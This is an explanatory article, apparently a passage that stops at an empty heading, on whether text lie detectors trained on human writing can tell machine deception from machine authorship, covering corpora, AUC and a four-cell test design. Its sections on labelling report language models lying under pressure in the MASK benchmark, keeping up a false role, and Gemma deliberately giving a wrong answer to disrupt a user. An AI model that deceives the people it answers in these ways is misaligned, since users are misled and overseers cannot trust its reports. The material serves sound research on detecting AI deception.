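# Telling deception from machine authorship when lie detectors trained on human text read AI output

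## How lie detectors learn from human writing, and how well they transfer

A text-based lie detector is a program that scores a written or transcribed statement, with a higher score meant to indicate a greater chance that the author is lying. It uses only the wording, not the facts of the case or the speaker's face and voice. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such programs for some 25 years, for use on police interviews, court testimony, online reviews and fraud, partly because unaided human judges, including professionals, often do no better than chance at detecting lies. Most of these programs are human-trained detectors, meaning that they learned to separate truth from deception using only text from people.

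A detector trained on human writing can also be run on machine text, meaning text that a language model (a program such as the one behind ChatGPT) wrote or reworded, but the score is hard to interpret. A high score may mean that the model lied, in the sense of stating something it holds to be false in order to have it believed, though that definition needs some work before it can apply to a model. The score may also reflect the fluency, length or hedging of machine prose, whatever the content. Telling these apart requires knowing what detectors learn from human writing, and how much of it still works when the topic or setting changes but all the writers are human.

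### From labelled statements to a score

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, describe the usual procedure in four steps. Researchers collect statements with known labels, turn each into numbers, fit a model to those numbers, and apply the model to new statements.

Two corpora, or collections of labelled text, show how much the method of collection matters. In 2011 Ott and colleagues took 400 hotel reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor, which they presumed genuine, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make up 400 more. Hippocorpus, which Sap and colleagues published in 2020, holds stories about memorable events. Some participants recalled an event from their own lives and summarised it; others then received a summary and invented a story to fit. Sap and colleagues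 wanted to compare memory with imagination, but later researchers relabelled the recalled stories as truthful and the invented ones as deceptive.

Turning text into numbers can be as simple as counting. A popular dictionary program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), counts the words in a statement that belong to categories such as self-reference, negation or negative emotion. Other detectors count every word, or every pair of neighbouring words. A basic model, logistic regression, then gives each count x a weight w and squeezes the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

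score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until lies in the training set tend to score near 1 and truths near 0. Newer detectors don't use the hand-made counts. Their builders fine-tune a language model, which means they take one already trained on a large body of general text, add a final layer with two outputs, "truthful" and "deceptive", and continue training on the labelled statements. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, made a detector by fine-tuning a model called ModernBERT with two passes through 4,542 Hippocorpus stories, each cut to about 500 characters.

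Turning a lie detector's scores into verdicts requires a threshold. Suppose a detector scores eight human statements. The four truthful ones get 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the four lies get 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the user flags everything at 0.5 or above, the detector catches three of the four lies, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four truths, a false-alarm rate of 25%. It classifies six of the eight statements correctly, so its accuracy is also 75%. Moving the threshold can change all three figures. AUC (short for "area under the curve") doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked truth. Here the lie scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. A detector with no information would get 0.5.

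Training rewards the model for using any pattern that correlates with the labels, whether or not it is a sign of lying. A pattern unrelated to what the labels mean is called a shortcut. In the hotel reviews, the truthful half comes from travellers who chose to post on a website and the deceptive half from paid crowd workers, so a detector can score well through the shortcut of telling the two groups apart. Ott and colleagues reported close to 90% accuracy with word pairs and LIWC categories, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of it was due to lying. Loconte and colleagues warn that the mixed origins may inflate results, which matters because 74 of the 289 reports in their review used these reviews or their later extension. Machine authorship poses a larger version of this problem, with a human and a machine in place of two groups of human writers.

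Hippocorpus is better matched, since recruited participants wrote both the recalled and the imagined stories about similar events. Its weakness is that participants invented the imagined stories on request, from someone else's summary, so they had less reason to deceive anyone than a suspect inventing an alibi.

### Why liars might write differently

Psychologists have given several reasons to expect that deception affects wording. According to reality monitoring, a theory that Johnson and Raye put forward in 1981, people remember sights, sounds, places and times from real experiences, so true accounts should contain more of these details than invented ones. The cognitive-load account holds that lying is mentally demanding because a liar has to make up a story and keep it consistent. Liars should therefore write more simply, with fewer words like "but" and "except" that draw distinctions.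 They may also distance themselves from what they say by using "I" and "my" less, or by hedging. The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars may avoid details someone could check, such as a name or a street.

Each idea has some support, but each cue is weak on its own. Meta-analysts express a cue's strength as Hedges' g, the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller in standard deviations. With equal numbers of each, a cue of strength g lets a judge reach an accuracy of Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using this conversion, Loconte and colleagues put single dictionary cues (g = 0.26) at 55.2% and verifiable detail (g = 0.49) at 59.7%. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), a meta-analysis of the verifiability approach, supports the approach's main prediction, but the effect was smaller when speakers had an incentive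 to appear credible, as liars outside the laboratory usually do.

Combined linguistic cues can detect deception more accurately than untrained people do. On 62 interviews, *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and Pietrini) reports 69.4% accuracy from features based on reality monitoring and cognitive load together, and 77.3% from features that software extracted without any theory. Untrained people got 54.7% on the same task. The gain of about eight points from the theory-free features is useful in practice but hard to interpret, because a feature without a theory behind it is harder to tell from a shortcut.

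The broadest estimate of these detectors' accuracy comes from a 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues, which pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets and found an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Fine-tuned language models did only a few points better than simple statistical ones, and large language models prompted for a verdict did slightly worse. The average is limited as evidence because only about one in eight reports used statements whose truth the researchers could check. The review also excluded deception by language models by design, so it can't be used to support a claimed accuracy on machine text.

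### A new corpus, with people still writing

Fewer than a quarter of the models in that review were tested on data from outside their own corpus. Those that were lost 4.7 percentage points on average. That average combines very different tests, since a separate dataset may contain much the same kind of statement as the original. Loconte and colleagues also cite detectors that fell to chance when they were trained on opinions and tested on statements about future plans.

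While choosing a detector for their experiment, Pfründer and colleagues tested the ModernBERT model they had trained on Hippocorpus, unchanged, on four other corpora of human statements.

| Human corpus | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocorpus stories held back from training | 83% | 27% | 0.86 |
| Hotel reviews (extended set of 1,600) | 50% | 37% | 0.61 |
| DecOp: opinions on disputed moral topics | 94% | 92% | 0.55 |
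| Plans for the coming week | 50% | 38% | 0.58 |
| Court testimony (121 statements) | 82% | 65% | 0.61 |

The choice of model made little difference. Three other models fine-tuned the same way had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on the same four corpora.

In the DecOp row, the detector caught 94% of the deceptive opinions but also flagged 92% of the honest ones, so it barely separated the two. Opinions on abortion or euthanasia contain few remembered events, and a detector trained on autobiographical stories may well treat their absence as a sign of invention, though this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the detector put nearly every text in this unfamiliar genre on the same side of the threshold, honest or not. People wrote all of these texts, but machine text could produce the same pattern.

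Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, fine-tuned a comparable model on part of DecOp and got 78% accuracy on the rest, compared with 51% for the Hippocorpus detector. So both corpora have patterns that separate their truths from their lies, but the patterns in Hippocorpus are almost useless on DecOp.

Individual cues also vary between corpora. Velutharambath and colleagues correlated dozens of features with honesty in each corpus. The use of "I" had a correlation of 0.30 with truthfulness in DecOp but only 0.12 in the statements about plans. LIWC's authenticity measure correlated with truth in two corpora of opinions and slightly with deception in one-sentence statements on freely chosen topics. Varied vocabulary, which the theories associate with honesty, correlated with deception in most of the corpora.

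### Deception without factual error

These results leave open whether there is a general signal of lying beyond the peculiarities of each corpus. Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that earlier successes came largely from how researchers had gathered the data, and built a set of corpora called DEFABEL to test this. Their labels depend only on whether writers believe what they argue. Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps is therefore honest when arguing that they do, and lying when arguing that the humps store fat, even though the second claim is the true one.

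In the later English version, each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, chose the one they believed most firmly, confirmed the choice and gave a reason. They then wrote two arguments, one for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The instructions promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said they would be posted on a public forum. Asking for the belief first addressed a flaw in the first German version, which had asked only after the writing, when arguing might already have changed participants' beliefs. The English corpus has 804 texts, half of them deceptive.

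None of the cues correlated significantly with deception in any of the three DEFABEL corpora after correction for the number of tests. The classifiers did no better. A fine-tuned model that reached 78% on DecOp, 72% on the one-sentence statements and 70% on plans got 53% on English DEFABEL, where guessing gives 50%. Velutharambath and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each corpus and tested it on held-back texts from the same corpus, so the low score doesn't reflect a failure to transfer. The model apparently learned nothing from the DEFABEL training texts that helped it identify lies.

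The null result does not rule out a weak signal. The English training set had 654 texts and the test set only 150, which puts a margin of about eight points on either side of the 53%. The task may also have hidden a signal. Everyone in DEFABEL was trying to persuade, on matters of little personal consequence, and the researchers suggest that a liar and a debater may write alike under those conditions. The result might be different for an alibi or a false invoice. The study does show that strong results on some well-known corpora do not carry over once researchers take factual error out of the label and give honest and dishonest writers the same task.

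In *Domain-independent deception*, Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025) argue instead that there are universal signals of deception. They looked for features useful in all of five kinds of real-world text: fake news, phishing emails, fraudulent job listings, political statements and product reviews. They found seventeen, mostly common function words such as "and" and "of" and grammatical categories such as personal pronouns. They also trained 100 models on all five kinds together. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, which they consider strong support for their view.

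Neither finding is quite that strong. A feature can be useful in two domains but indicate deception in one and honesty in the other, as authenticity did above. The 100 models also differed in their training settings, and good settings could improve performance on every kind of text even if the texts shared no signal of deception.

The more informative experiment trained models on one kind of deception and tested them on another. Of twenty such pairings, ten scored better than a coin flip and eight scored worse. The scores were F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are deceptive. This is a lenient test because a program that flags everything always beats a coin flip on F1. In a related run by Verma and colleagues, a detector trained on fake news got an F1 of 0.575 and an accuracy of 41% on phishing emails, barely better than the 0.571 and 40% it would get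 by flagging every email. Four of the ten successes were transfers to job listings, of which only 4% were fraudulent. The reported F1 scores above 0.95 on these listings cannot refer to the fraudulent class, given how many errors the same models made, so they are little evidence of how well the models detect fraud.

Some transfer may remain after these deductions, but it need not contradict DEFABEL, because "deceptive" means different things in the two studies. The political labels of Verma and colleagues come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and record whether a claim was false, whatever the speaker believed. Phishing emails and fake job adverts are both also meant to get a stranger to act, and words like "you" would serve that purpose in an honest advertisement too. Such signals could help a spam filter a good deal, but they are weak evidence that a particular author, human or machine,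 did not believe what they wrote.

### The four-cell design

Anyone who runs a human-trained detector on machine text therefore needs a test set with four groups: human truths, human lies, machine truths and machine lies. In this four-cell design, they report the scores for each group separately. The earlier example needs only two more rows to fit this design. Suppose machine wording halves every score and changes nothing else.

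| Cell | Scores | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human truths | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 25% |
| Human lies | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 75% |
| Machine truths | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0% |
| Machine lies | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0% |

Within the machine rows, the lies still outrank the truths as often as before, so the AUC is still 0.81. But the detector catches no machine lies, because every score in those rows is below the old threshold. Testing it only on human truths and machine lies would give an AUC of exactly 0.5 and suggest that it cannot recognise a model's lies, while testing it only on machine truths and human lies would give 0.97 and suggest that it is superb. Both tests mix the authorship effect with the deception effect. The authorship effect is the change in score from human to machine writing with honesty held fixed, as between the two rows of truths. The deception effect is the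 change in score from truth to lie with authorship held fixed, as between the first row and the second.

Before any comparison with machine text, the human cells should also be used to check that the detector works on people in the same setting. For this check, the human texts must come from the same task and format as the machine texts, and from outside the detector's training corpus. The Hippocorpus detector, for example, reaches an AUC of only 0.61 on hotel reviews written by people, so an AUC of 0.6 on machine-written reviews could not be blamed on the machine's style. The DecOp case is worse because 92% of honest human opinions are already flagged. The false-alarm rate on machine opinions therefore has almost no room to rise, and a large authorship effect could go unnoticed at that threshold.

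Researchers should therefore test the human truths and human lies first, and go on to machine text only if the AUC is clearly above 0.5 and the false-alarm rate has room to rise or fall. They should also check the human texts for machine-generated writing. While assembling DEFABEL, Velutharambath and colleagues found answers that seemed to come from text generators, judging by response times and telltale formatting. They removed the cases they could identify but acknowledged that they may have missed others. Any human texts collected online today could also include machine text, which would make the authorship effect look smaller than it is.

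## Decide what counts as a lie and as an honest answer from a model

The four-cell design needs sets of machine truths and machine lies, so a tester first has to decide which texts belong in each. With human writers, researchers usually settle this while collecting the text, for example by paying someone to invent a hotel stay or by asking writers what they believe before they start. A language model has no hotel stays to report, and its answer to a question about its beliefs can change with how the question is worded.

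Researchers have used four rules to label machine text as deceptive: it describes an experience no machine can have, it is false, someone told the model to deceive, or it contradicts what the model asserts at other times. These rules often give the same text different labels. Suppose a hotel beside a railway line has no pool. When asked neutrally, a model consistently answers that the hotel has a pool, which is a mistake, and that the trains are loud, which is correct.

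| Statement by the model | Claims an experience | False | Told to deceive | Contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I slept like a baby", in a review a user ordered | deceptive | deceptive | honest | deceptive |
| "There is a pool", to a guest who asks | honest | deceptive | honest | honest |
| "The trains are loud", after an instruction to mislead guests | honest | honest | deceptive | honest |
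| "The rooms are quiet", to a guest about to book | honest | deceptive | honest | deceptive |

Each of the four statements gets different labels under different rules, so the choice of rule determines what a detector has to find. A poor choice can also make the label correlate so closely with authorship that no later analysis can separate the two.

### Treating all machine text about experience as deceptive

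In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) added 400 reviews written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to Ott and colleagues' reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels, half of which came from TripAdvisor and half from paid workers. Their prompt asked for a positive 120-word review and did not mention deception, but they labelled all 400 as deceptive because a chatbot cannot have stayed in a hotel.

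For each review, they estimated thirteen traits of the supposed author: age, gender, five personality traits, empathy, and five "behavioural latent traits", statistical factors that earlier researchers extracted from the wording of Facebook posts. The estimates came from models trained on social-media text, and some are rough. For instance, the empathy model's predictions correlated at only 0.26 with people's questionnaire scores.

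Giorgi and colleagues compared the groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Human truths and lies were close together. In their text, the researchers report a significant difference only for empathy (a distance of 0.155), although they also mark two latent traits as significant in the appendix. ChatGPT's reviews differed significantly from both human groups on twelve of the thirteen traits and varied less than people's on most of them. On openness, ChatGPT's distance was 0.435 from human truths and 0.338 from human lies, compared with 0.110 between the two human groups.

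They also report that ChatGPT was closer to human lies than to human truths on 11 of the 13 traits. Their tables show this for only nine, and on four of those the two distances differ by less than 0.03.

The most quoted result is an AUC of 0.966, which the abstract presents as a measure of how well the thirteen traits distinguish truthful from deceptive language. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three pairwise comparisons, and the 0.966 comes from one of them. The last column gives results for a baseline that used only word count and average word length.

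| Comparison | What differs | AUC, 13 traits | AUC, two length measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and human truths | author and label | 0.966 | 0.981 |
| ChatGPT and human lies | author only | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| Human truths and human lies | label only | 0.678 | 0.585 |

Machine authorship accounts for most of the 0.966 AUC. Classifiers easily separate ChatGPT's reviews from people's even when both are labelled "deceptive", but they have trouble separating people's truthful reviews from their deceptive ones. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two groups' mean scores in standard deviations. On that assumption, the gap is about 2.6 for the 0.966, 2.0 for authorship and 0.65 for lying. The last two do not add up exactly to the first because each comes from a different classifier, but the gap due to authorship is about three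 times the gap due to lying.

The length baseline did better than the psychological traits in both comparisons involving ChatGPT, probably in part because the prompt set ChatGPT a 120-word target that TripAdvisor's reviewers didn't have.

Giorgi and colleagues suggest another reading, that deceptive text may have something in common whoever writes it. They base this on ChatGPT's reviews being somewhat harder to tell apart from human lies than from human truths. But ChatGPT and the paid workers both wrote to order about hotels they had not visited. A shared lack of first-hand detail could make their reviews similar without any shared sign of intent to deceive.

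A supplementary test by the same researchers shows the problem with the label more clearly. On estimated age, the main ChatGPT reviews were 0.380 away from truthful human reviews, but a set of shorter GPT-4 reviews was 0.058 away. Neither model had stayed in any of the hotels, so both sets were equally deceptive under this rule. The difference must have come from the model, the prompt or the settings.

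*Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) used the same three kinds of hotel review. It found ChatGPT's writing more analytic, more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read than people's, and could classify texts as human or machine with 66% to 86% accuracy. In *Paper Reading* (2023), the blogger lobbyboy-dray reran some of the statistics on the study's open data. The average score for emotional wording was 12.1 for ChatGPT, 7.7 for human lies and 7.3 for human truths, and the difference between the two human groups was not significant. On analytic style, ChatGPT (71.1) was much closer to human truths (69.4) than to human lies (61.5). Whether machine text resembles human lying therefore depends on the feature measured.

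Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), in *MAiDE-up*, compared 10,000 reviews from the travel site Booking.com with 10,000 by GPT-4, in ten languages. They told GPT-4 to write as a well-travelled tourist reviewing hotels it had stayed in. Their best classifier told the two sets apart with 94.8% accuracy, and native speakers did so with 71.5%. The researchers call this deception detection, but every "deceptive" review was by GPT-4, every "real" one came from Booking.com, and they did not analyse any human lies. The native speakers also seem to have judged authorship, since they tended to mark complex and formal reviews as AI-generated.

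There is a reasonable case for calling such text inherently deceptive. People read hotel reviews because they expect the writer to have been there, and "I slept like a baby" misleads them whatever the model believes. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues more generally that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people usually apply to one another. A review site that wants only first-hand accounts could use this label without deciding whether models have beliefs, but it would need a detector of machine authorship rather than a lie detector.

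The label is useless for testing a lie detector because it leaves no machine text that counts as truthful. Without such text, a tester can't measure how often the detector wrongly flags truthful machine text, or how deception changes what a model writes. A program that only counted words could look like an excellent lie detector. Giorgi and colleagues themselves call for future work on both honest and dishonest machine text. Honest text requires a task that a model can do truthfully, such as describing a hotel's facilities from a fact sheet without claiming to have stayed there.

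### Labelling by falsity

Labelling false texts as deceptive and true ones as honest solves that problem, since models produce plenty of true statements. Testers can check the labels against public records, and the labels track a real harm, because a reader who acts on a false statement may suffer even if nobody meant to deceive. But this approach counts honest mistakes as lies, which DEFABEL avoided for human writers by basing its labels on their beliefs. Models often state falsehoods fluently with no sign of a plan to mislead. The article *New sources of inaccuracy* distinguishes these "hallucinations" from human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to biased reasoning or attempts to deceive.

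*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to believe the statement. Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A tester who labelled every false statement a lie could therefore rank the models trained with more computing power as more honest when they were less honest.

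Suppose a detector trained on human text scores an AUC of 0.5 on a model's true and false statements. The score alone doesn't show whether the detector missed the model's lies or the false statements were mistakes, in which case there were no lies to find.

A falsity label also does not remove the authorship effect. In *Human vs. Machine Deception*, Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT rewrite 500 human-written fake news articles with the same false claims. All 1,000 articles are deceptive under that label, yet a classifier using features such as sentence length and vocabulary separated the human versions from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.992. A single readability index reached 0.952.

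A narrower version of the rule excludes accidental errors without requiring a belief. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines AI "lies" as falsehoods that are "actively selected for". A booking assistant that learned to call every room quiet because this increased sales would be lying in that sense. The definition could be useful for regulation, but to apply it, a tester would need to know how the assistant was trained, which its text doesn't reveal.

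### Labelling by instruction or role

In many experiments, testers label a model's answer honest or deceptive based on the prompt. They ask for an honest answer in one condition and a deceptive one in the other, or give the model a role with something to hide. This takes little effort and produces both honest and deceptive text from the same model. But the label can be wrong, because the model may not have done what the testers asked.

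Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that pressured models to say something false. In some, the model had to play a character with a motive to lie, and in others it had to produce disinformation. Ten well-known models of the time lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. In the rest they were honest, evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Labelling every response as a lie would therefore have been wrong 37% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

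Labelling speakers by role creates a similar problem within a conversation. Researchers have labelled players of the party game Mafia by their secret role, but a player on the deceptive side still says many true things.

Even when a model says something false, it may be playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which the model is a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction in which the agent snaps to attention, keeps a calm face and assures the president that all is secure. The reply is dishonest under the MASK rules. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader, and Gemini may have been doing something similar. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such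 prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. This only suggests that Gemini had seen the scenario as artificial, since the question itself may have made it look that way.

Role-play is a problem for a detector that relies on wording, even if one counts it as lying. The deceptive replies may be full of stage directions and dialogue while the honest ones are plain answers, so the detector could separate them by genre. An instruction to deceive can also change a reply's length or tone in ways unrelated to the false claim.

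Smith and colleagues also ask how deliberate the behaviour is. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. They consider a model closer to the opossum if it was trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, because it is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. The psychological theories behind human-trained detectors concern people who construct a false account and try to make it convincing. A trained reflex may involve neither, so a detector that missed it could still work on deliberate lies.

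### Labelling by the model's own beliefs

The remaining rule compares the statement with what the model asserts when it has no reason to deceive. This rule comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a lie, and it lets machine text count as either truthful or deceptive. It requires checking what the model believes, and Ren and colleagues provide a workable procedure for this.

The researchers begin with a proposition that has a definite answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details to see whether the belief stays the same when the wording changes. Another language model classifies each reply as "yes", "no" or "no clear answer". The researchers treat the answer as the model's belief if the replies agree, and record "no belief" if the replies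 conflict.

They then compare the belief with the model's reply to the pressure prompt. Suppose the neutral answers were all "yes", which is correct for a rate of 11.4%, and the model then wrote a press statement putting poverty below 5%. That statement would be a lie, but it would be an honest error if the neutral answers had all been "no". Evasive replies and cases with no belief don't count as lies. A tester building a four-cell set should keep them out of the honest cell too, and report their number.

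A tester can supply some facts in the prompt instead of asking the model what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one MASK category has no belief questions because its prompts already contain the relevant facts. But the secret-agent scenario belongs to this category, so supplying a fact does not guarantee that the model treats it as real.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found 86.4% agreement with the automatic labels. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. This agreement is good enough to compare how often different models lie, but label errors matter more when testing a detector. If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong at random, a detector with a true AUC of A will have a measured AUC of e + (1 − 2e)A. With e at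 13.6%, the disagreement rate in the hand check, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.86, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 would measure 0.72.

The errors aren't necessarily random, either. Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole MASK transcripts and found that it often disagreed with the benchmark's labels. In one case, a church's assistant was asked whether staff knew of rodents in the building. The assistant admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details, including that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. The benchmark counted the reply as honest because it checked only the claim about what staff knew. A tester can reduce this problem by using short texts with a single claim, or by checking every factual claim in a longer one.

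A contradiction may also mean that the prompt changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when they told it to stop role-playing, and gave up the claim only after extensive questioning or contrived prompts. When they instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, the request to stop role-playing easily brought back its usual identity, as it almost always did after the MASK scenarios. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

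A tester can borrow this method by telling the model, after collecting each text, to drop any role and then asking it about the claim again. If the model returns to its original belief, a changed belief is a less likely explanation. If it doesn't, the case is ambiguous, because a model keeping up a lie would give the same answer as one whose belief had changed. Smith and colleagues point out that repeated questioning works well when a model has no reason to deceive but may fail when it is sustaining a lie. Excluding all ambiguous cases would make the labels cleaner but might remove the models that lie most persistently.

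Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated plan to mislead is about as clear a label as a tester can get. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, used such reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs of 13 models trained to lie. They report that earlier models of this kind often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which makes detectors' successes and failures on them hard to interpret. Labels based on reasoning are also biased, since they miss any deception the model doesn't put into words. A tester who uses them must also remove the reasoning before running the detector, which may otherwise respond to the stated plan instead of the lie.

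Intention is harder to establish than belief. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out and defines lying as generating statements the model believes to be false. This definition is simpler, but it also counts fiction and some odd cases as lies. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses from a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The definition counts this as a lie because the answer contradicted Gemma's belief, though it was hardly meant to fool anyone.

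The hotel review raises the same difficulty. A model that writes "I slept like a baby" will probably answer, if asked, that it has never slept, so a test for contradiction alone would again count every first-person review as a lie. But the user who ordered the review knows a machine wrote it, and the person deceived is whoever later reads it as a guest's account. Testers should therefore specify the audience and what it knows, and avoid tasks that require a model to invent human experiences. They should also limit their claims to false assertions because, as Anthropic notes, a model can conceal a great deal without making any.

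No rule is free of errors, so it helps to record for each machine text whether it claims a human experience, whether it is false, what the prompt asked for and whether it contradicts the belief check. The tester can then score the same detector under each label. For example, an AUC of 0.80 with the prompt as the label and 0.55 with the belief check would suggest that the detector responded mainly to how the prompt changed the writing.

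## Measure what machine wording alone does to the score

Once the labels are settled, a tester can measure how much a detector's score changes when a machine rewords a text without changing its honesty. The simplest method starts with human statements already known to be truthful or deceptive. The tester asks a language model for a plain paraphrase of each one, with no mention of truth or deception, and runs the detector on both versions. A true account of a hotel stay is still true after a model tidies its grammar, so if its score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the new wording caused the rise.

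Suppose a tester does this with 200 truthful statements, and the detector flags 40 of the originals (20%) and 58 of the paraphrases (29%). The totals conceal changes in both directions. Perhaps 8 statements lost their flag and 26 gained one. With b and c as the numbers of changes in each direction and n as the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 2.8 percentage points here. The false-alarm rate therefore rose by 9 points, give or take 5.6. If the tester had compared 200 human statements with 200 unrelated machine ones, the margin would have been about 8.4 points. Pairing each text with its own paraphrase makes the test more precise because the topic and the facts stay the same.

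This works only if the paraphrase keeps the same claims. A model that drops a street name or adds a friendly receptionist changes the content as well as the wording, and an invented detail can make a truthful statement false. The method also can't measure the effect of what a model chooses to mention or leave out when it composes its own account, because the paraphrase takes its content from someone else's.

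The tester should reword both truths and lies and report accuracy on each separately, because an overall figure can't show whether the detector is missing lies or flagging truths. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, ran 17 detectors on true and false news about COVID-19, both in the original wording and in paraphrases by GPT, Llama and the older model PEGASUS. Every detector was most accurate on the human versions and lost 0.8 to 6.8 points on the paraphrases. They conclude that paraphrased fake news is harder to detect. But their scores combine true and false articles, so the drop could equally come from detectors flagging more true articles as fake.

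The effect of machine wording had no consistent direction on a second dataset, LIAR, which sorts politicians' statements into six grades of truthfulness. But the detectors graded only about a quarter of the original human statements correctly, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common grade, so the LIAR results provide almost no evidence about machine wording.

### Detectors that had seen machine text only as fakes

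Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They took true and false articles about celebrities from the GossipCop collection and about politics from PolitiFact. They then had ChatGPT reword true articles and write new false ones from the headlines and short descriptions of false articles by people, and named the enlarged collections GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++. The labels record whether an article is false, not whether its writer lied, but the control works the same way because rewording a true article leaves it true.

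One detector, a fine-tuned language model called RoBERTa-Large, correctly classified 80.91% of the truthful human articles in GossipCop++ but only 24.24% of the truthful articles that ChatGPT had reworded. Its false-alarm rate therefore rose from 19% to 76%. The other nine detectors' false-alarm rates each rose by at least 35 percentage points. RoBERTa-Large also detected 99.88% of ChatGPT's fakes, compared with 77.97% of the human ones.

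Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs from each collection and gave the originals and their paraphrases almost the same marks for readability, apparent authenticity and news style. A tester therefore can't rule out an authorship effect just because the paraphrases read naturally.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers trained their detectors, although the study's title suggests that fake-news detectors in general are biased against machine text. ChatGPT wrote half of the fake articles in the training data and none of the true ones, so the detectors could classify every machine-written article there correctly by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style. The same shortcut would lead them to flag honest articles in that style. Because these detectors were not trained only on human text, the jump from 19% to 76% can't be used to estimate how machine wording affects one that was.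 Su and colleagues caution that the bias arises from their training data and model designs, and that other set-ups might give different results.

The results on PolitiFact++ seem much weaker at first. The table gives false-alarm rates for three of the ten detectors.

| Detector | GossipCop++, human truths | GossipCop++, reworded truths | PolitiFact++, human truths | PolitiFact++, reworded truths |
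|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 19% | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 7% | 62% | 29% | 58% |
| ALBERT-Large | 7% | 42% | 9% | 40% |

On PolitiFact++, RoBERTa-Large labeled 30.41% of truthful human articles as true, and 25.77% of machine-reworded ones. The gap of under five points shows little authorship effect, but the detector was already wrong about most of the truthful human articles. ALBERT-Large was much more accurate on those articles, and its false-alarm rate rose by 31 points after rewording. Someone who had tested only RoBERTa-Large might have concluded that machine rewording doesn't cause false alarms on political news.

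The study is unclear about which dataset it used for training. It describes using "PolitiFact++ and GossipCop++ as the training and test dataset, respectively", yet it reports test results on both. The researchers probably trained on GossipCop++, as two of them did in a later study, because PolitiFact++ has only a few hundred articles. The sample counts also seem to have been swapped. The study lists 4,169 truthful human articles in GossipCop++ and 8,168 reworded articles for PolitiFact++, but PolitiFact++ has only 194 truthful human articles, so the second count is impossible if each was reworded once. The later study gives 8,168 truthful human articles and 4,169 reworded ones, both in GossipCop++. Neither problem explains an increase of 57 points, but the later counts are the better starting point for anyone repeating the experiment.

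### The same test with only human text in training

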